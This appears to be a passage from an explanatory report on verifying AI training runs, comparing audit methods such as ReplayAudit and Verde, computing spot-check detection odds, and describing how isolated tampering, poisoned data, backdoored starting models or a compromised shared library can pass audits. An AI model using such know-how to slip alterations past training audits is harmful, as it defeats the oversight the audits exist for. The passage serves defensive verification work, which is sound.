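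*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The trainer has to seal its records before the auditor chooses which steps to rerun. In one test, on a model with seven billion parameters, a run of 100 steps contained three planted faults. The auditor found a false report at the eighth of ten randomly chosen steps and stopped there. Checking those eight steps took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself, because the auditor had to start from the nearest saved checkpoint each time.

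| Method | Largest model tested | Training time, relative to normal | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times | At least one honest auditor |
| Verde | 1 billion | About 1.6 times, for each company | At least one honest company |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | About 5 times | Auditors cover the steps that matter |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times | The trainer cannot forge the recording program |
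| ReplayAudit | 14 billion | 1.13 to 1.5 times, measured at 7 billion | The auditor has matching hardware and software |

These figures come from different models and hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods' overhead. None of the tests covered reinforcement learning with a reward model. An auditor could rerun an update using the recorded answers and rewards, but would also have to rerun the policy and the reward model to check that those answers and rewards were genuine.

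### What a spot check can find

An auditor who cannot afford to repeat a whole run can choose segments at random. Suppose the auditor reruns 5% of them, and k segments contain an alteration. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

A spot check with a 5% chance of catching any one altered segment has about a 23% chance of catching at least one of five, and about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of catching at least one of fifty. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching widespread tampering than a few isolated changes.

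The formula treats each segment as a separate draw, so an auditor who chooses a fixed number without repeats is slightly more likely to find an altered one than the formula implies. If ten of 200 steps were altered and the auditor reruns ten of the 200, Xia and colleagues calculate a 40.9% chance of finding at least one altered step, compared with 40.1% from the formula. The difference would rarely matter in practice.

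Altering one segment changes all the weights that follow, but it doesn't make later segments fail the audit. The auditor reruns each segment from the weights saved at its start, so a later segment passes if the trainer processed those weights correctly, even if they were already corrupt. The auditor would therefore have to rerun 92% of the run to have a 92% chance of finding a single altered segment.

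Xia and colleagues tried to improve the chance of selecting an altered step by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or weight changes. For a target chance of 90%, this reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, which did not stand out in the records. The researchers also used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check, but a real auditor would not have that knowledge.

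The calculation also assumes that the trainer can't predict the auditor's choices or change the records afterwards, and that an honest rerun reproduces the result exactly. The auditor must also have the real data and checkpoints. An honest training run would pass every check even if the declared data was already poisoned or the starting model had a backdoor.

### The auditor's own software

These methods mainly address a dishonest trainer. In a supply chain attack, the trainer may be honest but have installed a compromised library, so the most important assumption is that the auditor's software is clean.

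If a compromised training library altered the loss at every step, an auditor with clean software would find the mismatch in the first segment. An auditor using the same compromised library would repeat the alteration, so every segment would match and the chance of detection would fall from nearly 100% to zero. An auditor using ReplayAudit could easily make this mistake, because identical results require matching software, and the obvious way to get it is to install the versions in the trainer's lock file, including the compromised package.

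Having several trainers does not solve the problem if they all use the same library. In Verde, honest companies running the same compromised package would return the same wrong result, so the referee would have no dispute to settle. Open-1B's volunteers can use different hardware, but the exact comparison depends on RepOps, which is proprietary. A fault in RepOps could affect both the original run and the audit.

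Auditors could reduce the risk by rebuilding their packages from source code that they or others had reviewed. A stronger check, similar to Wheeler's second compiler, would use independently written software that gives identical results. Badash and colleagues have built one part of this, a program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplication of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched in every test, including on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Auditors could use it to check Nvidia's closed libraries without running them. But a training step includes many other operations, and auditors would need trustworthy versions of those too.

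Teams can also use exact repetition to test a library update before adopting it. They run the same short training job with the old and new versions in a deterministic mode. If the weights match exactly, the update did not change the training calculations in that job. verl's documentation suggests such tests for finding silent effects of code changes. Deterministic mode is slower, but that hardly matters for a short test.

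A difference between the old and new versions' results is harder to interpret, because many updates change the calculations on purpose, including the one that introduced the DeepSpeed optimizer bug. Matching results can also mislead, because malicious code could stay inactive during a short test, as event-stream's did in internal builds. The comparison is useful only if the old version is sound.
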